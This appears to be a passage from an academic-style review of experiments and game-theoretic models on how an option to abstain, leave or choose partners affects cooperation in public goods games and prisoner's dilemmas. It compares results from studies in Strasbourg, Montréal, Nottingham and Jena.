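In each of 57 rounds, a computer picked six of the 14 students. The six first chose between taking €1.25 and joining the game. Those who joined then decided whether to contribute €1.25, without knowing how many others had joined. The experimenters multiplied the pot by 3.6 and divided it equally among those who had joined. Everyone then saw the choices and payoffs on a large screen, without names. To imitate a larger population, the experimenters told the students that the computer would sometimes replace a player with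 a recorded strategy from an earlier session. In units of €1.25, the game has the same values as the running example (n = 6, r = 3.6 and σ = 1).

During the first seven rounds, the experimenters showed made-up choices on the screen to test whether a majority of one kind would cause the shift that the model predicts. Six groups saw mostly abstainers, eight mostly cooperators and six mostly defectors. The majorities caused the predicted shift in the eighth round, when students who had seen mostly defectors tended to abstain, those who had seen mostly abstainers tended to contribute, and those who had seen mostly cooperators tended to defect.

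The screen showed real choices for the remaining 50 rounds. When the most common strategy changed from one round to the next, it changed in the predicted direction significantly more often than in the opposite one. The researchers also lined up the groups at the round in which a given strategy first peaked, and the other two strategies then rose in the expected order. That order supports the model, though the first strategy's decline proves little because any strategy tends to decline after its peak.

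The model was less accurate about how common each strategy would be.

| | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Abstainers among those invited | at least 42% | 33% |
| Cooperators among participants | 38% | 43% |
| Defectors among participants | 62% | 57% |
| Average payoff of abstainers | €1.25 | €1.25 |
| Average payoff of cooperators | €1.25 | €1.32 |
| Average payoff of defectors | €1.25 | €1.46 |

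Students joined more often than the model predicts, and those who joined also contributed more often than it predicts. Only 33% stayed out, so groups were too large for contributing to earn more than defecting. At that level of abstention, the formula for the payoff difference predicts that cooperators earn about 14 cents less per round than defectors, and the observed gap was also 14 cents. The model therefore described the incentives roughly correctly, but many students contributed even though defecting would have earned them more.

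Cooperators' contributions helped participants earn an average of about €1.40 per round, somewhat more than the €1.25 for staying out but far less than the €3.25 that full cooperation would have brought. The difference between cooperators' earnings and €1.25 could have been due to chance, but defectors clearly earned more than predicted. In the model, such a surplus should attract more defectors until it disappears. It was still there after 50 rounds, and the shares of the three strategies were fairly steady over the last 30.

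The same 14 students also stayed together throughout. Each played about 24 rounds and saw the results of the other rounds. They couldn't single anyone out, but they could stop contributing after seeing many defectors. Some of the shifts between strategies may therefore have been retaliation against the group as a whole, which the model excludes.

A larger problem is that the experiment had no compulsory control group. Students chose to contribute about 30% of the time over the last 30 rounds, and Semmann compares this with earlier compulsory experiments, in which contributions usually fell close to zero. But the Honduran villagers, who had to take part, were still giving about half of their money after ten rounds. Even when all six students joined, a contributor got back 60 cents of each euro, compared with 50 cents in many other experiments, and this could have encouraged giving whether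 or not students could stay out. The results are good evidence that people move between the three strategies in the predicted order, but they don't show how much less the same students would have contributed if they had been forced to take part.

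## Leaving one group for another, and who chooses to enter

In the models of Hauert and colleagues, players are grouped at random, but people can often leave a partner who cheats them and look for another, or refuse to deal with someone in the first place. Either choice may bring cooperators together more often, even if nobody changes their behaviour. Most of the theory concerns pairs, and much of it doesn't carry over to larger groups.

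### How leaving brings cooperators together

Suppose 40 cooperators and 40 defectors form pairs at random and play the public goods game with c = 1 and r = 1.4. Two cooperators earn 0.40 each. If only one partner cooperates, that player loses 0.30 and the other gains 0.70. Two defectors earn nothing. A pair stays together only if both partners cooperated, and everyone else finds a new partner at random.

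The first round produces about 10 pairs of cooperators, 20 mixed pairs and 10 pairs of defectors. Only the 10 cooperative pairs stay together, so 20 cooperators and 40 defectors look for new partners. A defector now has a one-in-three chance of meeting a cooperator, down from one in two.

| Round | Cooperators with a cooperative partner | Cooperators' average payoff | Defectors' average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
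| 1 | 50% | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 67% | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 75% | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 80% | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| 6 | 86% | 0.30 | 0.10 |

Cooperators earn more per round from the third round on, and more in total by the end of the sixth. Theorists call the rule of leaving after a defection "conditional dissociation" or "Out-for-Tat". Cooperators who follow it never have to defect in return or know anything about a new partner.

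### Why newcomers have to wait

The example overstates how well cooperators do, because its cooperative pairs never break up by accident. In real life partners die, move away or change jobs, so cooperators keep returning to look for new ones. If nearly everyone cooperates, a defector can cheat someone new each round and earn 0.70, while loyal partners earn 0.40. Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara (2008), in *Voluntarily Separable Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, proved that universal cooperation from the first meeting cannot be an equilibrium when either partner can leave and strangers know nothing of each other's past. Grim trigger doesn't prevent this, because the defector leaves before the punishment starts.

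One solution is for every new relationship to begin badly. Both partners defect for a fixed number of rounds, then cooperate, and each leaves if the other departs from this pattern. A player who defects once cooperation has begun gains 0.30, but must go through the opening again with someone else and loses 0.40 in each round of it. Those losses matter only if the old partnership would have lasted that long. If s is the chance that both partners survive to the next round, T opening rounds are enough to deter defection when

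0.40(s + s² + … + s^T) ≥ 0.30.

| Chance that the pair continues (s) | Opening rounds needed | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1 | 0.36 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 0.30 |
| 0.50 | 2 | 0.10 |
| 0.45 | 4 | 0.02 |
| Below 0.43 | No number is enough | |

In theory, partners who could not separate would do better, because they could use grim trigger, cooperate from the start and earn 0.40 a round whenever s is at least 0.43. The right to leave therefore lowers the payoff from cooperation between two people in this model. Its advantage is that it frees cooperators from partners who would have defected anyway.

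Any two newcomers would gain by skipping the opening, but if everyone skipped it, players would again gain by cheating and moving on. Some information about the past reduces the need to wait. *Voluntarily Separable Prisoner's Dilemma with Reference Letters* presents a later version of the model in which partners who have reached the cooperative stage can write each other reference letters. These letters shorten the opening even though nobody can verify their contents.

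A population in which everyone always defects and then leaves their partner is also an equilibrium, but a fragile one. Some players may instead defect once, stay if their partner also defected, and then cooperate. They do as well as anyone against the constant defectors and better when paired with each other, so they can spread.

### When most people cooperate at once

Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara also found that a mixed population can avoid much of the waiting. In one of their examples, mutual cooperation pays 55 and mutual defection pays 0. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 60, and the cooperator loses 1. Each player has a 95% chance of surviving to the next round. Some players cooperate immediately, and the others wait one round before doing so. When the two kinds meet, the one who waits defects against the other, and they separate.

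There is a stable mixture in which nearly nine in ten players cooperate immediately. They can tolerate an occasional bad match because it lasts only one round, whereas a good match lasts about ten on average. Players who wait also make it risky to cheat and leave, since the next partner may be one of them. The average payoff is about 54, compared with about 50 if everyone waits a round. However, the immediate cooperators die out unless they start as more than about half of the population.

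### Starting over, and learning to leave

Computer scientists have studied the same problem as repeated games with restarts, which Berker and Conitzer introduced in 2024. Pairs of anonymous players follow an agreed sequence of actions, and if one deviates, both start the sequence again with someone new. The low-payoff start of the sequence is called a "hazing period".

The opening can include partial cooperation as well as defection. Fleischmann, Fragkia and Berker (2025), in *Beyond Symmetry in Repeated Games with Restarts*, give an example in which partners earn 8 each if they cooperate fully, 2 if they cooperate halfway and 1 if they defect. Defecting earns 17 against a full cooperator and 11 against a halfway one. Suppose partners defect once, cooperate halfway once and then cooperate fully. Someone who always defects in the second round and starts over averages (1 + 11)/2 = 6, and someone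 who waits until the third averages (1 + 2 + 17)/3 = 6.67. Both do worse than the 8 they could have had by staying. Without the halfway step, cheating in the second round would average 9, so the arrangement would fail. Partners can therefore begin with small commitments and make larger ones once they would lose enough by leaving. Finding the opening that sacrifices the least payoff is computationally hard in general, so people may well settle for one that is longer than necessary.

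In *Convergence of Replicator Dynamics in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Restarts*, Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026) simulated a large evolving population whose members play in pairs. The population tended to settle on more opening rounds of defection than stable cooperation requires. Players earn 5 for cheating a cooperator, 3 each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection. With one opening defection, very patient players are indifferent between cooperating and repeatedly cheating and restarting, because alternating between 1 and 5 also averages 3. Stable cooperation therefore needs two opening defections, yet more starting points led to longer openings. This is likely because when two players disagree about when to begin cooperating, the one who waits longer exploits the other. The same two players meet again after a restart, so the model represents what players lose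 by starting over but not the search for a better partner.

Players can learn to leave defectors without being told to. Fleischmann and colleagues cite two 2024 studies, one by Leung and Turrini and one by Leung and others, in which computer agents learned by trial and error how to act and whether to keep their partners. Most of the agents came to use Out-for-Tat. These results, which also concern pairs, suggest that leaving is an easy response to discover, but they are weak evidence about how people behave because the agents were simple programs.

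Russell, Nugent and Bara (2026), in *Mean-field imitation dynamics on fast assortative networks*, modelled a form of partner choice in which players interact in pairs across a network. Players interact more often with cooperative neighbours and less often with others, rather than breaking links. They also copy neighbours who earn more. When links adjusted much faster than behaviour, the population ended up cooperating more than one in which everyone interacted equally. In simulations that began with a uniform spread of cooperation levels, the difference was negligible until the benefit of cooperating reached about three times its cost.

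The option to leave also limits what one player can force on another. In an ordinary repeated game between two players, certain strategies fix a relationship between their payoffs whatever the other player does. These strategies can use gains in later rounds to make up for losses in earlier ones. Kangas (2026), in *Strategic Exit and Unilateral Control*, proves that this fails if the other player can leave at any time, since the later rounds may never come. A player can then enforce only relationships that balance on average in every round. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, this requires cooperating with the same probability in every round, and the players' totals then depend on how long they stay together. If that probability is one half, 1.5 times the player's own expected total plus 3.5 times the partner's always equals 11.25 times the expected number of rounds.

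The theorem shows what a player can guarantee, but not which strategies will spread. Kangas contrasts it with models of partner choice by Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara, Izquierdo and colleagues (2021), and Graser and colleagues (2025). These researchers treat leaving as a choice within the game and study equilibrium, evolution or the search for new partners.

### Cooperators who expect cooperation

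Cooperators may also end up together because they are more willing to enter. Orbell and Dawes (1991) proposed in *A “Cognitive Miser” Theory of Cooperators Advantage* that people predict what strangers will do from what they themselves intend to do. Cooperators would therefore enter because they expect others to cooperate, while defectors would expect the opposite and stay away.

This reverses what self-interest would predict if everyone had the same expectations. Take a two-person game in which mutual cooperation pays $2 each and mutual defection costs $1 each. If only one player defects, the defector gains $3 and the cooperator loses $2. Staying out pays nothing. If both a cooperator and a defector think that 45% of people cooperate, the cooperator expects to lose 20 cents by playing and the defector expects to gain 80. If instead the cooperator expects 70% of people to cooperate and the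 defector expects only 20%, the cooperator expects to gain 80 cents and the defector expects to lose 20, so only the cooperator enters, whether or not either is right about other people.

Orbell and colleagues describe two experiments of this kind in their 1994 paper. Participants first earned $20 by reading politicians' statements and answering a long questionnaire. They counted the money, put it in plastic bags and left the bags in view on a table in the next room. Six people then sat around that room without discussing their choices, and each made one anonymous decision about each of the other five. Two of the five decisions used the game above, and the other three had different stakes. Someone who cheated five cooperators would double the $20, and a cooperator cheated by all five would lose it.

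In one experiment, 108 people had to play with everyone. In another, 108 different people could opt out of any pairing, in which case both people got nothing from it. When people had to play, men and women cooperated in 42% to 52% of their choices, depending on their own and their partner's sex. When they could opt out, they chose to play about two-thirds of the time and cooperated in 52% to 59% of those cases.

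Orbell and Dawes (1993) report that intending cooperators did better relative to intending defectors when people could opt out. Intending cooperators were more willing to play, and there was no evidence that they could recognise defectors and avoid them. The higher rate of cooperation among players could have come from defectors staying away, so it doesn't show that being able to opt out made anyone more cooperative.

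The sums were small. Across both experiments in the 1994 paper, people took home an average of less than $21, when full cooperation would have given them $30. Sorting may not account for all of the gain from opting out, because at the cooperation rates observed when everyone had to play, people lost money on average in the two games with the highest stakes. They could therefore save money by avoiding those games, whoever their partner was.

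A later experiment is less encouraging about people's ability to choose partners. *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games* predicted that people would make random mistakes when judging who would cooperate, but they rejected intending cooperators more often than intending defectors. If defectors can make themselves seem like good partners, free choice of partner may work in their favour.

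### Why groups are harder to sort

Leaving a group hurts the remaining cooperators as well as the defectors, just as withholding a contribution does. A group without defectors is also harder to find than a single cooperative partner, and one defector who joins later can cause all the cooperators to leave.

People may be slower to leave than this reasoning implies. In the experiment reported in *Do Cooperators Exit More Readily than Defectors?*, members of groups of nine chose whether to cooperate and then whether to accept their payoff or take a random payment instead. Cooperators always earned less than defectors by staying, so the researchers expected them to leave more often, but they did not. *Group formation and cooperation in social dilemmas*, a survey of 62 studies by Guido, Robbett and Romaniuc (2019), reports that cooperators were if anything slightly less likely to leave. Such loyalty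 helps the group retain contributors, but it also leaves them with the defectors.

Defectors can also move. In Ehrhart and Keser's *Mobility and Cooperation* (1999), people in separate societies of nine played a public goods game for 30 rounds and could move between groups or found new ones. Players received 10 units of money and paid 5 whenever they moved, and a contribution returned less to each member in a larger group. Cooperative groups attracted newcomers, many of whom came to free-ride. Contributions then fell, and the more cooperative members left to start new groups.

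Cooperators would have done best by settling in groups of their own, but free-riders always caught up with them. Making it easier to move may not help them. Kobayashi (2014), in *Mobile Social Dilemmas in an Experiment*, compared different levels of mobility among 168 people and found that more movement sped up this cycle without changing how much people cooperated.

Money only partly explains why high contributors move away from the low contributors who follow them. Guido and colleagues describe a 2016 experiment in which Robbett gave some people a higher return from the public good than others. People with the high return usually entered empty communities first and contributed a lot, while those with the low return followed and contributed less. The high-return group kept moving away even when the newcomers didn't lower their earnings. Crowding explained only about half of the movement.

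Cooperators can sometimes keep free-riders from following them into a new group if joining it requires a sacrifice that free-riders are unwilling to make. In an experiment by Brekke and others (2011), people chose between three-person groups that paid each member a fixed bonus and three-person groups that gave the same amount to the Red Cross instead. People who had contributed more in an earlier round tended to choose the charitable groups, where contributions stayed higher and steadier. When the experimenters removed the donation and still paid no bonus in those groups, few people chose them and cooperation broke down, apparently because the sacrifice had to mean something to the people making it. However, Aimone and others (2013) found that cooperators would give up part of the return on their private money to separate themselves from free-riders, even with no charity involved.

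Guido and colleagues pooled the experimental data and found no significant difference in contributions between groups that people had formed themselves and groups that experimenters had sorted. Cooperators were also no more likely to end up with other cooperators when they chose their own group. Because the comparison is with deliberate sorting, it doesn't show whether choosing a group is better than having to stay in a random one.

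### Letting members decide who joins

If free-riders follow cooperators into open groups, members could refuse to admit them. Nakamaru and Yokoyama (2014), in *The Effect of Ostracism and Optional Participation on the Evolution of Cooperation*, compared open and closed membership in simulations of 100 players. Each round, the simulation randomly divided the players into groups of about five candidates. Everyone knew everyone else's reputation, which rose by one point after a contribution and fell by one after a defection. All players started as defectors, and successful behaviour spread over 10,000 generations.

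Cooperation never became established when candidates could look at the group's reputation and decide for themselves whether to join, whether they judged the group by its best member, its worst member or the average. Although careful cooperators could avoid bad groups, they could not stop defectors from joining good ones.

Cooperation did evolve when the group could turn candidates away, provided that a candidate had to satisfy every member or meet the average of the members' standards. It did not evolve when one member's approval was enough, because a single lenient member could let a defector in. Nakamaru also interviewed a woman on the Japanese island of Sado who belonged to a savings club with seven or eight other elderly women. At every meeting each member pays in and one takes the whole fund, so someone who has already had a turn could stop paying. The club admits a newcomer only if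 all its members agree.

Nakamaru and Yokoyama contrast the failure of open membership with earlier studies in which abstainers helped cooperation. The contrast is smaller than it seems, because they considered only values of r between 1 and 2, and cooperators in Hauert and colleagues' model also cannot persist among random strangers unless r is above 2. Players who stayed out also received a payoff of zero in the simulations, so they gained nothing by leaving a group of defectors. The case for admission rules is stronger than the case against open membership, although it depends on accurate reputations and on members being able to exclude people without lowering their own payoffs.

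Ahn and others tested both kinds of restriction on people in 2008. Twelve participants played a public goods game for 20 rounds and could ask to change groups before each round. One rule let them leave freely but required a majority of the new group to admit them. Another let them join any group but required permission to leave their own. A third let them move as they liked. Voters saw the last five contributions of the person asking to move.

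Contributions were highest when groups controlled entry. Rejected people gave more until a group accepted them, so the rule changed behaviour as well as sorting people. But members kept their groups small, and average earnings were lower than under the other rules because more people could have shared the good in this game without reducing its value to others. In a 2009 follow-up in which larger groups suffered from crowding, controlled entry also raised total earnings.

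Controlling exit had the opposite effect on contributions in the 2008 experiment. Groups were most reluctant to release their highest contributors. People who were refused permission to leave retaliated by giving less, and cooperation unravelled from the early rounds.

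## What people do in experiments when they may leave

Researchers can test whether an option to leave helps by running the same game with and without it. Semmann's experiment, in which students could abstain, had no compulsory version. Other experiments did, and their results seem to conflict. In some, people who could leave contributed more than people who couldn't. In others they contributed about the same, and in one they earned less. Knowing how each researcher measured success makes these results easier to reconcile.

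### Three measures of success

Suppose an experimenter gives four people 10 tokens each, doubles whatever they contribute and divides the result equally among the participants. Two people always contribute 8 tokens and two always contribute 2. The experimenter then offers 11 tokens to anyone who stays out, and the two low contributors accept because they expect the others to contribute little.

| | Everyone takes part | Low contributors stay out |
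|---|---|---|
| Contribution per participant | 5 | 8 |
| Contribution per person invited | 5 | 4 |
| Earnings of each high contributor | 12 | 18 |
| Earnings of each low contributor | 18 | 11 |
| Total earnings | 60 | 58 |

The average participant now contributes 60% more, entirely because of a change in who takes part (selection). Contributions per person invited have fallen by 20%, and the four people together earn slightly less. The high contributors still have reason to welcome the option to leave, since they no longer share the pot with people who put in little.

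Contributions per person invited can also be misleading, because they leave out what people earn elsewhere. Total earnings include that income and the cost of any break-up.

### Groups that could sit out a round

Boun My and Chalvignac, in *Voluntary participation and cooperation in a collective-good game*, put 135 students in Strasbourg into fixed groups of five for 20 rounds. Each student received 10 tokens per round, and every token contributed paid 0.75 tokens to each participant, however many took part. Nine groups had to play every round. In nine others, students could sit out any round and receive 11 tokens, and in the last nine they could sit out and receive 16. Those who took part saw the number of other participants before contributing and the total contribution afterwards.

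Students in the compulsory groups contributed 43% of their tokens on average. Students who could leave for 11 tokens contributed 33%, and those who could leave for 16 contributed 35%, or 39% counting only participants. None of these averages differed statistically significantly from that of the compulsory groups, so there is no sign that the option to leave raised contributions on either measure.

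The favourable result is that contributions declined less over time when people could leave for the higher of two payments. Boun My and Chalvignac left out the first three and last three rounds, then compared the first half of the remaining rounds with the second. Contributions fell by 14% in the compulsory groups, by 18% when leaving paid 11, and by only 4% when it paid 16. Counting only those who chose to participate, contributions in the groups with the higher exit payment rose by 3%.

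This steadiness followed a steep early drop. Over the first five rounds, contributions fell by 22% in the groups with the higher exit payment and by 3% in the compulsory groups. The groups with an exit had caught up by about round 14, and the two averages were almost equal from then on. One group had a large influence on the average for the higher exit payment. Its contributions rose by 58% from the first ten rounds to the last ten, while no other group with that payment had an increase of more than 4%.

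Still, the option to leave seems to have changed behaviour in some groups. In about a third of the groups offered the higher payment for leaving, the more generous members left first. The others, now in a poor group with an attractive alternative, either left too or began to contribute more. The generous members later came back. This didn't happen when leaving paid 11, presumably because that was too little to make leaving a believable threat.

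When sitting out paid 11 tokens, students did so only 3.5% of the time, and when it paid 16, they did so 16% of the time. Leaving is the best strategy only if the others contribute little. In a full group where everyone contributes the same amount, each member earns more than 16 tokens once that amount exceeds 2.2, and the average contribution was well above that. Boun My and Chalvignac think most students stayed because they failed to see that leaving was best whatever the others did, but these payoffs contradict the claim that it was.

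Under the payoff rule, average contributions of 43% imply that members of the compulsory groups earned about 21.8 tokens per round. The rule also implies that students who could leave for 16 tokens averaged at most about 20.6, and those who could leave for 11 averaged at most about 19.1. With only nine groups of each kind, the gap may be due to chance, but it doesn't support the idea that being able to leave raised earnings.

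### Pairs who could refuse team pay

*Voluntary versus Enforced Team Effort* reports a clearer increase in contributions, from an experiment with 64 students in Montréal. The students worked in fixed pairs for 30 periods, and in each period they chose an effort between 0 and 100. Under team pay, each partner received ten times the pair's average effort. Under private pay, each received nine times their own effort. In either case, an effort of e cost the student e²/10. Half of the pairs always had team pay. The other half had it only in periods when both partners chose it.

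A team does best if both partners choose an effort of 50, which earns them 250 each. But half the return from any extra effort goes to the partner, so a self-interested person would stop at 25. Self-interested partners should therefore refuse team pay, because they would earn 187.5 each, less than the 202.5 that each could earn on private pay with an effort of 45.

Both partners nevertheless accepted team pay in 45% of periods. Their effort in those periods averaged 50.1, compared with 35.7 when team pay was compulsory. After each team period, they could work out each other's effort from the average.

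The researchers see this result as support for Lin's argument that a right to leave encourages effort, but the threat that Lin described doesn't seem to have caused it. Players didn't become significantly more likely to choose private pay after a partner had worked little. In the first team period, effort was also about the same whether team pay was voluntary (45.0) or compulsory (41.9). The gap opened later, as one would expect if pairs that worked well together kept choosing team pay and the others gave up on it.

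The researchers repeated the experiment with partners whose effort costs differed, and found no significant difference in effort. Partners with unequal costs have no obvious common target, so they may have found it harder to agree on how much each should do.

### Six partners at once

In *Multiple prisoner's dilemma games with(out) an outside option* (Hauk 1999), students in Barcelona played in groups of seven. Each played a separate two-person prisoner's dilemma with each of the other six for ten rounds, and everyone knew the number of rounds. They then played nine more ten-round games with the same people, identified by new numbers. In each pairing, both players gained 5 if they both cooperated and lost 1 if they both defected. If only one defected, the defector gained 7 and the other lost 6. In one version, students could refuse individual partners in any round, and both students in that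 pairing then got 0 for the round.

Hauk called a relationship cooperative if both partners cooperated for at least four rounds in a row, and active if they played each other in at least five of the ten rounds. Each version had 63 relationships, and the published percentages correspond to the following numbers.

| Game | Compulsory: cooperative | Optional: cooperative | Optional: active |
|---|---|---|---|
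| 1 | 4 | 12 | 33 |
| 2 | 10 | 18 | 32 |
| 4 | 19 | 18 | 27 |
| 7 | 29 | 20 | 26 |
| 10 | 35 | 20 | 27 |

In the last game, 74% of active relationships were cooperative when students could refuse a partner, compared with 56% of all relationships when they couldn't. Hauk concludes that choosing partners enhances cooperation. But the students who could refuse had fewer cooperative relationships in that game, 20 compared with 35. The option to refuse tripled the number of cooperative relationships at the start, but from the fourth game on, the students without it had more.

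Hauk's remarks on losses suggest a reason. Mutual defection cost money, and people try hard to avoid losses. Compulsory players could avoid this loss only by getting their partner to cooperate, while players who were free to leave could stop playing. Leaving saved each partner 1 per round compared with mutual defection, but earned them 5 less than mutual cooperation. The compulsory players probably earned more by the end.

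Neither comparison is very reliable, because each version had only three sets of students and the sets differed a lot. In the last game, cooperation in the compulsory sets ranged from 24% to 65%. Hauk's main statistical test compares averages for the ten rounds, which aren't independent because they come from the same people.

In a third version, mutual defection paid 1, more than refusing to play. Some students refused anyway, giving up money to send a signal. Seven of the 21 used refusal in the opening rounds to show that they wanted to cooperate, or understood it that way, and in one set nearly all the cooperation began like this. Only 16 relationships were cooperative in the last game, but Hauk had no compulsory version with the same payoffs, so the results don't show whether the option to refuse helped cooperation.

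### How exit can deter defection in a single round

In all of these experiments, people met repeatedly and decided whether to take part after seeing how earlier rounds had gone. This makes it hard to separate the effect of choosing whom to join from the effect of being able to leave. Nosenzo and Tufano (2015, *Entry or Exit?*) separated the two effects using a game that pairs of students in Nottingham played only once.

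Each student in a pair had 20 tokens. A token earned its owner 3 points if kept, or earned both students 2 points each if contributed. If both kept everything, each earned 60 points, and if both contributed everything, each earned 80. In the entry version, the students chose whether to play before contributing. In the exit version, they contributed first, saw each other's contributions and could then cancel the game. If either student stayed out or cancelled, each received 61 points.

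The ability to cancel works as retaliation within the round. Suppose that Ana contributes all 20 of her tokens.

| Ben contributes | Ana earns if the game stands | Ben earns if the game stands | Each earns if Ana cancels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 80 | 61 |
| 15 | 70 | 85 | 61 |
| 11 | 62 | 89 | 61 |
| 0 | 40 | 100 | 61 |

If Ben contributes nothing, Ana gains 21 points by cancelling. Ben can foresee this, so he expects 80 points if he matches her contribution and 61, rather than 100, if he defects. This deters him without a later round, because Ana responds before anyone is paid.

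The threat of cancelling does less to deter smaller amounts of cheating. If Ben contributes 11 tokens, Ana earns 62 points and Ben earns 89, and a self-interested Ana would accept that. If she expects Ben to do this, she will contribute less herself, and so will Ben. Between purely self-interested players, contributions fall until each gives at most two or three tokens. At two tokens each, both earn 62 points. If one cut back to one token, the other would earn only 60 and would cancel.

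Students contributed far more than that. Contributions averaged 47% of their tokens in the exit version, compared with 22% when they had to play. With the exit option, the share who contributed nothing fell from 43% to 25%, and the share who contributed everything rose from 6% to 24%. Many students were willing to lose money to punish a partner. They cancelled the game in 80% of cases when they had contributed more than their partner, but in only 10% when they had contributed the same or less. Ben would therefore risk having the game cancelled even if he contributed only a little less than Ana.

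The option to leave also made contributing safe, since nobody had to end up with fewer than 61 points. Nosenzo and Tufano believe the threat of leaving mattered more than this protection, but their design doesn't separate the two effects. Some students may have offered 20 tokens because they could take them back.

At least one partner cancelled in 76% of pairs, so only 16 of the 68 students received the payoffs from their contributions. Those 16 averaged 76.4 points, but the average over all 68 students was 64.6, almost the same as the 64.5 that students earned when they had to play.

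### Why choosing to enter did not help

In the entry version, contributions averaged 22%, the same as in the compulsory version. Since 86% of students chose to play, selection could have had little effect on the average. Nosenzo and Tufano therefore ran another version in which students who stayed out received 70 points. Only half of the 154 students chose to play, and the average contribution was still about 22%.

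Orbell and Dawes theorized that cooperators enter because they expect others to be like themselves. This experiment supported only the part about expectations. Students first played a different game that showed whether they would return a partner's cooperation. Those who returned it believed that 48% of the others would too, while those who didn't expected 31% to. But neither cooperativeness nor optimism significantly predicted who entered. People who described themselves as willing to take risks were more likely to enter, though such people aren't necessarily generous.

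This differs from the earlier experiments of Orbell and Dawes, in which people who intended to cooperate were more willing to play. Nosenzo and Tufano attribute the difference to details of the setting but could not identify which ones.

### The same experiments on all three measures

The next table gives the result when people could leave, followed by the result when participation was compulsory. Figures per person invited count anyone who didn't take part as contributing nothing to the joint project. For the Montréal pairs, earnings are an average of team and private pay, weighted by how often each applied.

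| Experiment | Contribution per participant | Contribution per person invited | Earnings per person invited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boun My and Chalvignac, leaving pays 16 | 39% / 43% | 35% / 43% | at most 20.6 / 21.8 |
| Hauk, cooperative relationships in the last game | 74% / 56% | 32% / 56% | no figure |
| *Voluntary versus Enforced Team Effort*, equal costs | 50.1 / 35.7 | 22.5 / 35.7 | 195 / 192 |
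| *Voluntary versus Enforced Team Effort*, unequal costs | 32.3 / 30.2 | 23.3 / 30.2 | 120 / 95 |
| Nosenzo and Tufano, entry | 22% / 22% | 16% / 22% | 63.5 / 64.5 |
| Nosenzo and Tufano, exit | 82% / 22% | 19% / 22% | 64.6 / 64.5 |

The 82% in the last row refers to the few pairs whose contributions took effect. The 47% reported above includes offers that students later withdrew.

In every row, people contributed less to the joint project, per person invited, when they could leave. Some of the differences are small, and the Strasbourg one wasn't significant. The large gains appear only among those who stayed.

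The results for earnings are less one-sided, because people who left could earn something elsewhere. In the Montréal pairs with equal costs, those who left earned less than they could have, because only about half of the choices under private pay were the best one. If everyone on private pay had chosen an effort of 45, average earnings in the voluntary pairs would have been about 210 instead of 195, so the nearly equal totals partly reflect mistakes unrelated to cooperation.

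The pairs with unequal costs were the exception on earnings. They earned about a quarter more when team pay was voluntary, although they worked hardly any harder. Effort was much more erratic under compulsory team pay, especially among partners with high costs, and this raised average costs because cost rises with the square of effort. For those partners, a steady effort of 30 costs 112.5 per period, while alternating between 0 and 60 produces the same average output at an average cost of 225. The option may have helped these pairs coordinate, which a count of contributions would not show. But with only eight pairs of each kind, the size of the gain is uncertain.

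### When easy exit makes people poorer

In *Better stuck together or free to go?*, Gaudeul, Crosetto and Riener (2017) found that people earned most when leaving was impossible or very costly. Their 316 participants in Jena, nearly all students, played 32 periods in pairs. Each had three partners in succession, for 8, 14 and 10 periods, and knew that a partnership had a 95% chance of continuing after each period.

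In each period, participants first chose between a joint project and one of their own. They then learned their partner's choice and chose an effort of up to 10, which they paid for whether or not the project succeeded. A joint project succeeded with probability √(z/22), where z was the partners' combined effort. Success usually paid each partner 20, but in half of the sessions one partner got 24 and the other 16. Participants never saw each other's effort, so they couldn't tell whether a project had failed because of low effort or bad luck.

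The researchers varied how attractive it was to work alone. In one version nobody could leave, and in another people could leave but earned no prize if they did. In the other three, people who left could win the usual prize by working alone, with a bonus worth 0, 2 or 4 free units of effort.

| Working alone | Periods with both partners in the joint project | Average payoff in a joint project | Average payoff alone | Average payoff overall |
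|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible | 100% | 7.9 | | 7.9 |
| No prize | 98% | 8.0 | −1.1 | 7.9 |
| Prize, no bonus | 87% | 8.0 | 4.4 | 7.4 |
| Bonus of 2 | 63% | 8.2 | 5.8 | 7.1 |
| Bonus of 4 | 30% | 8.1 | 7.4 | 7.2 |

Joint projects paid equally well in every version. This suggests that easy exit neither drove out lazy partners nor frightened them into working, since either should have made the surviving projects pay more. Instead, more people worked alone, where they earned less. Overall earnings fell by about a tenth between the first version and the fourth.

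That loss is probably real but less certain than the published significance tests suggest, because the tests treat about 2,000 results in each version as independent, although only about 60 people produced them.

When participants left, they usually had a fairly accurate idea of how hard their partner was working, but they underestimated the chance that their partner would stay by between 20 and 29 percentage points. In the three versions that offered a prize for working alone, 158 of the 178 departures were by people who expected enough effort from their partner to make staying worthwhile if the partner also stayed. Someone left alone in the joint project earned only about 3 or 4 on average, and many people seem to have left to avoid that outcome.

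People were also more likely to leave after a project had failed, even after accounting for how the failure changed their expectations. Gaudeul and colleagues interpret this as punishment, but partners who had been left didn't generally work harder when the other person returned. When the bonus was 4, people seldom returned.

With the largest bonus, however, leaving was less of a mistake than it looks. If the prize is 20, the success formula implies that someone working alone with a bonus of 4 can expect about 8.5 by choosing the best effort, which is more than joint projects paid. People working alone in this version earned only 7.4, partly because they didn't choose that effort. With a bonus of 2, the most they could expect was about 6.5. Even two purely selfish partners would have made about 6.8 each from a joint project, so those who left usually earned less than they would have by staying.

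### What separates the good results from the bad one

Nosenzo and Tufano's exit version more than doubled contributions but left average earnings unchanged, so their result differs less from the Jena result in earnings than in contributions. The remaining difference probably comes from how people left and what they knew.

In the Montréal and Nottingham experiments, when one partner left, both moved to the outside option, so nobody could get stuck alone in a joint project or gain by leaving first. In Jena, a participant whose partner left could end up on worse terms than that partner, and fear of this caused many of the break-ups. Releasing both partners together would remove that fear, but it would also let either partner end a project that the other wanted to continue.

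Partners in Montréal and Nottingham could also see or work out each other's contributions, so they could leave in response to what the other person had done. In Jena, by contrast, participants sometimes punished hard-working partners for bad luck. The Jena result is a problem for Lin's hypothesis, because farmers were supposed to judge one another by the harvest, which could fail in bad weather just as a project in Jena could fail by chance.

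### Did people change, or did different people stay?

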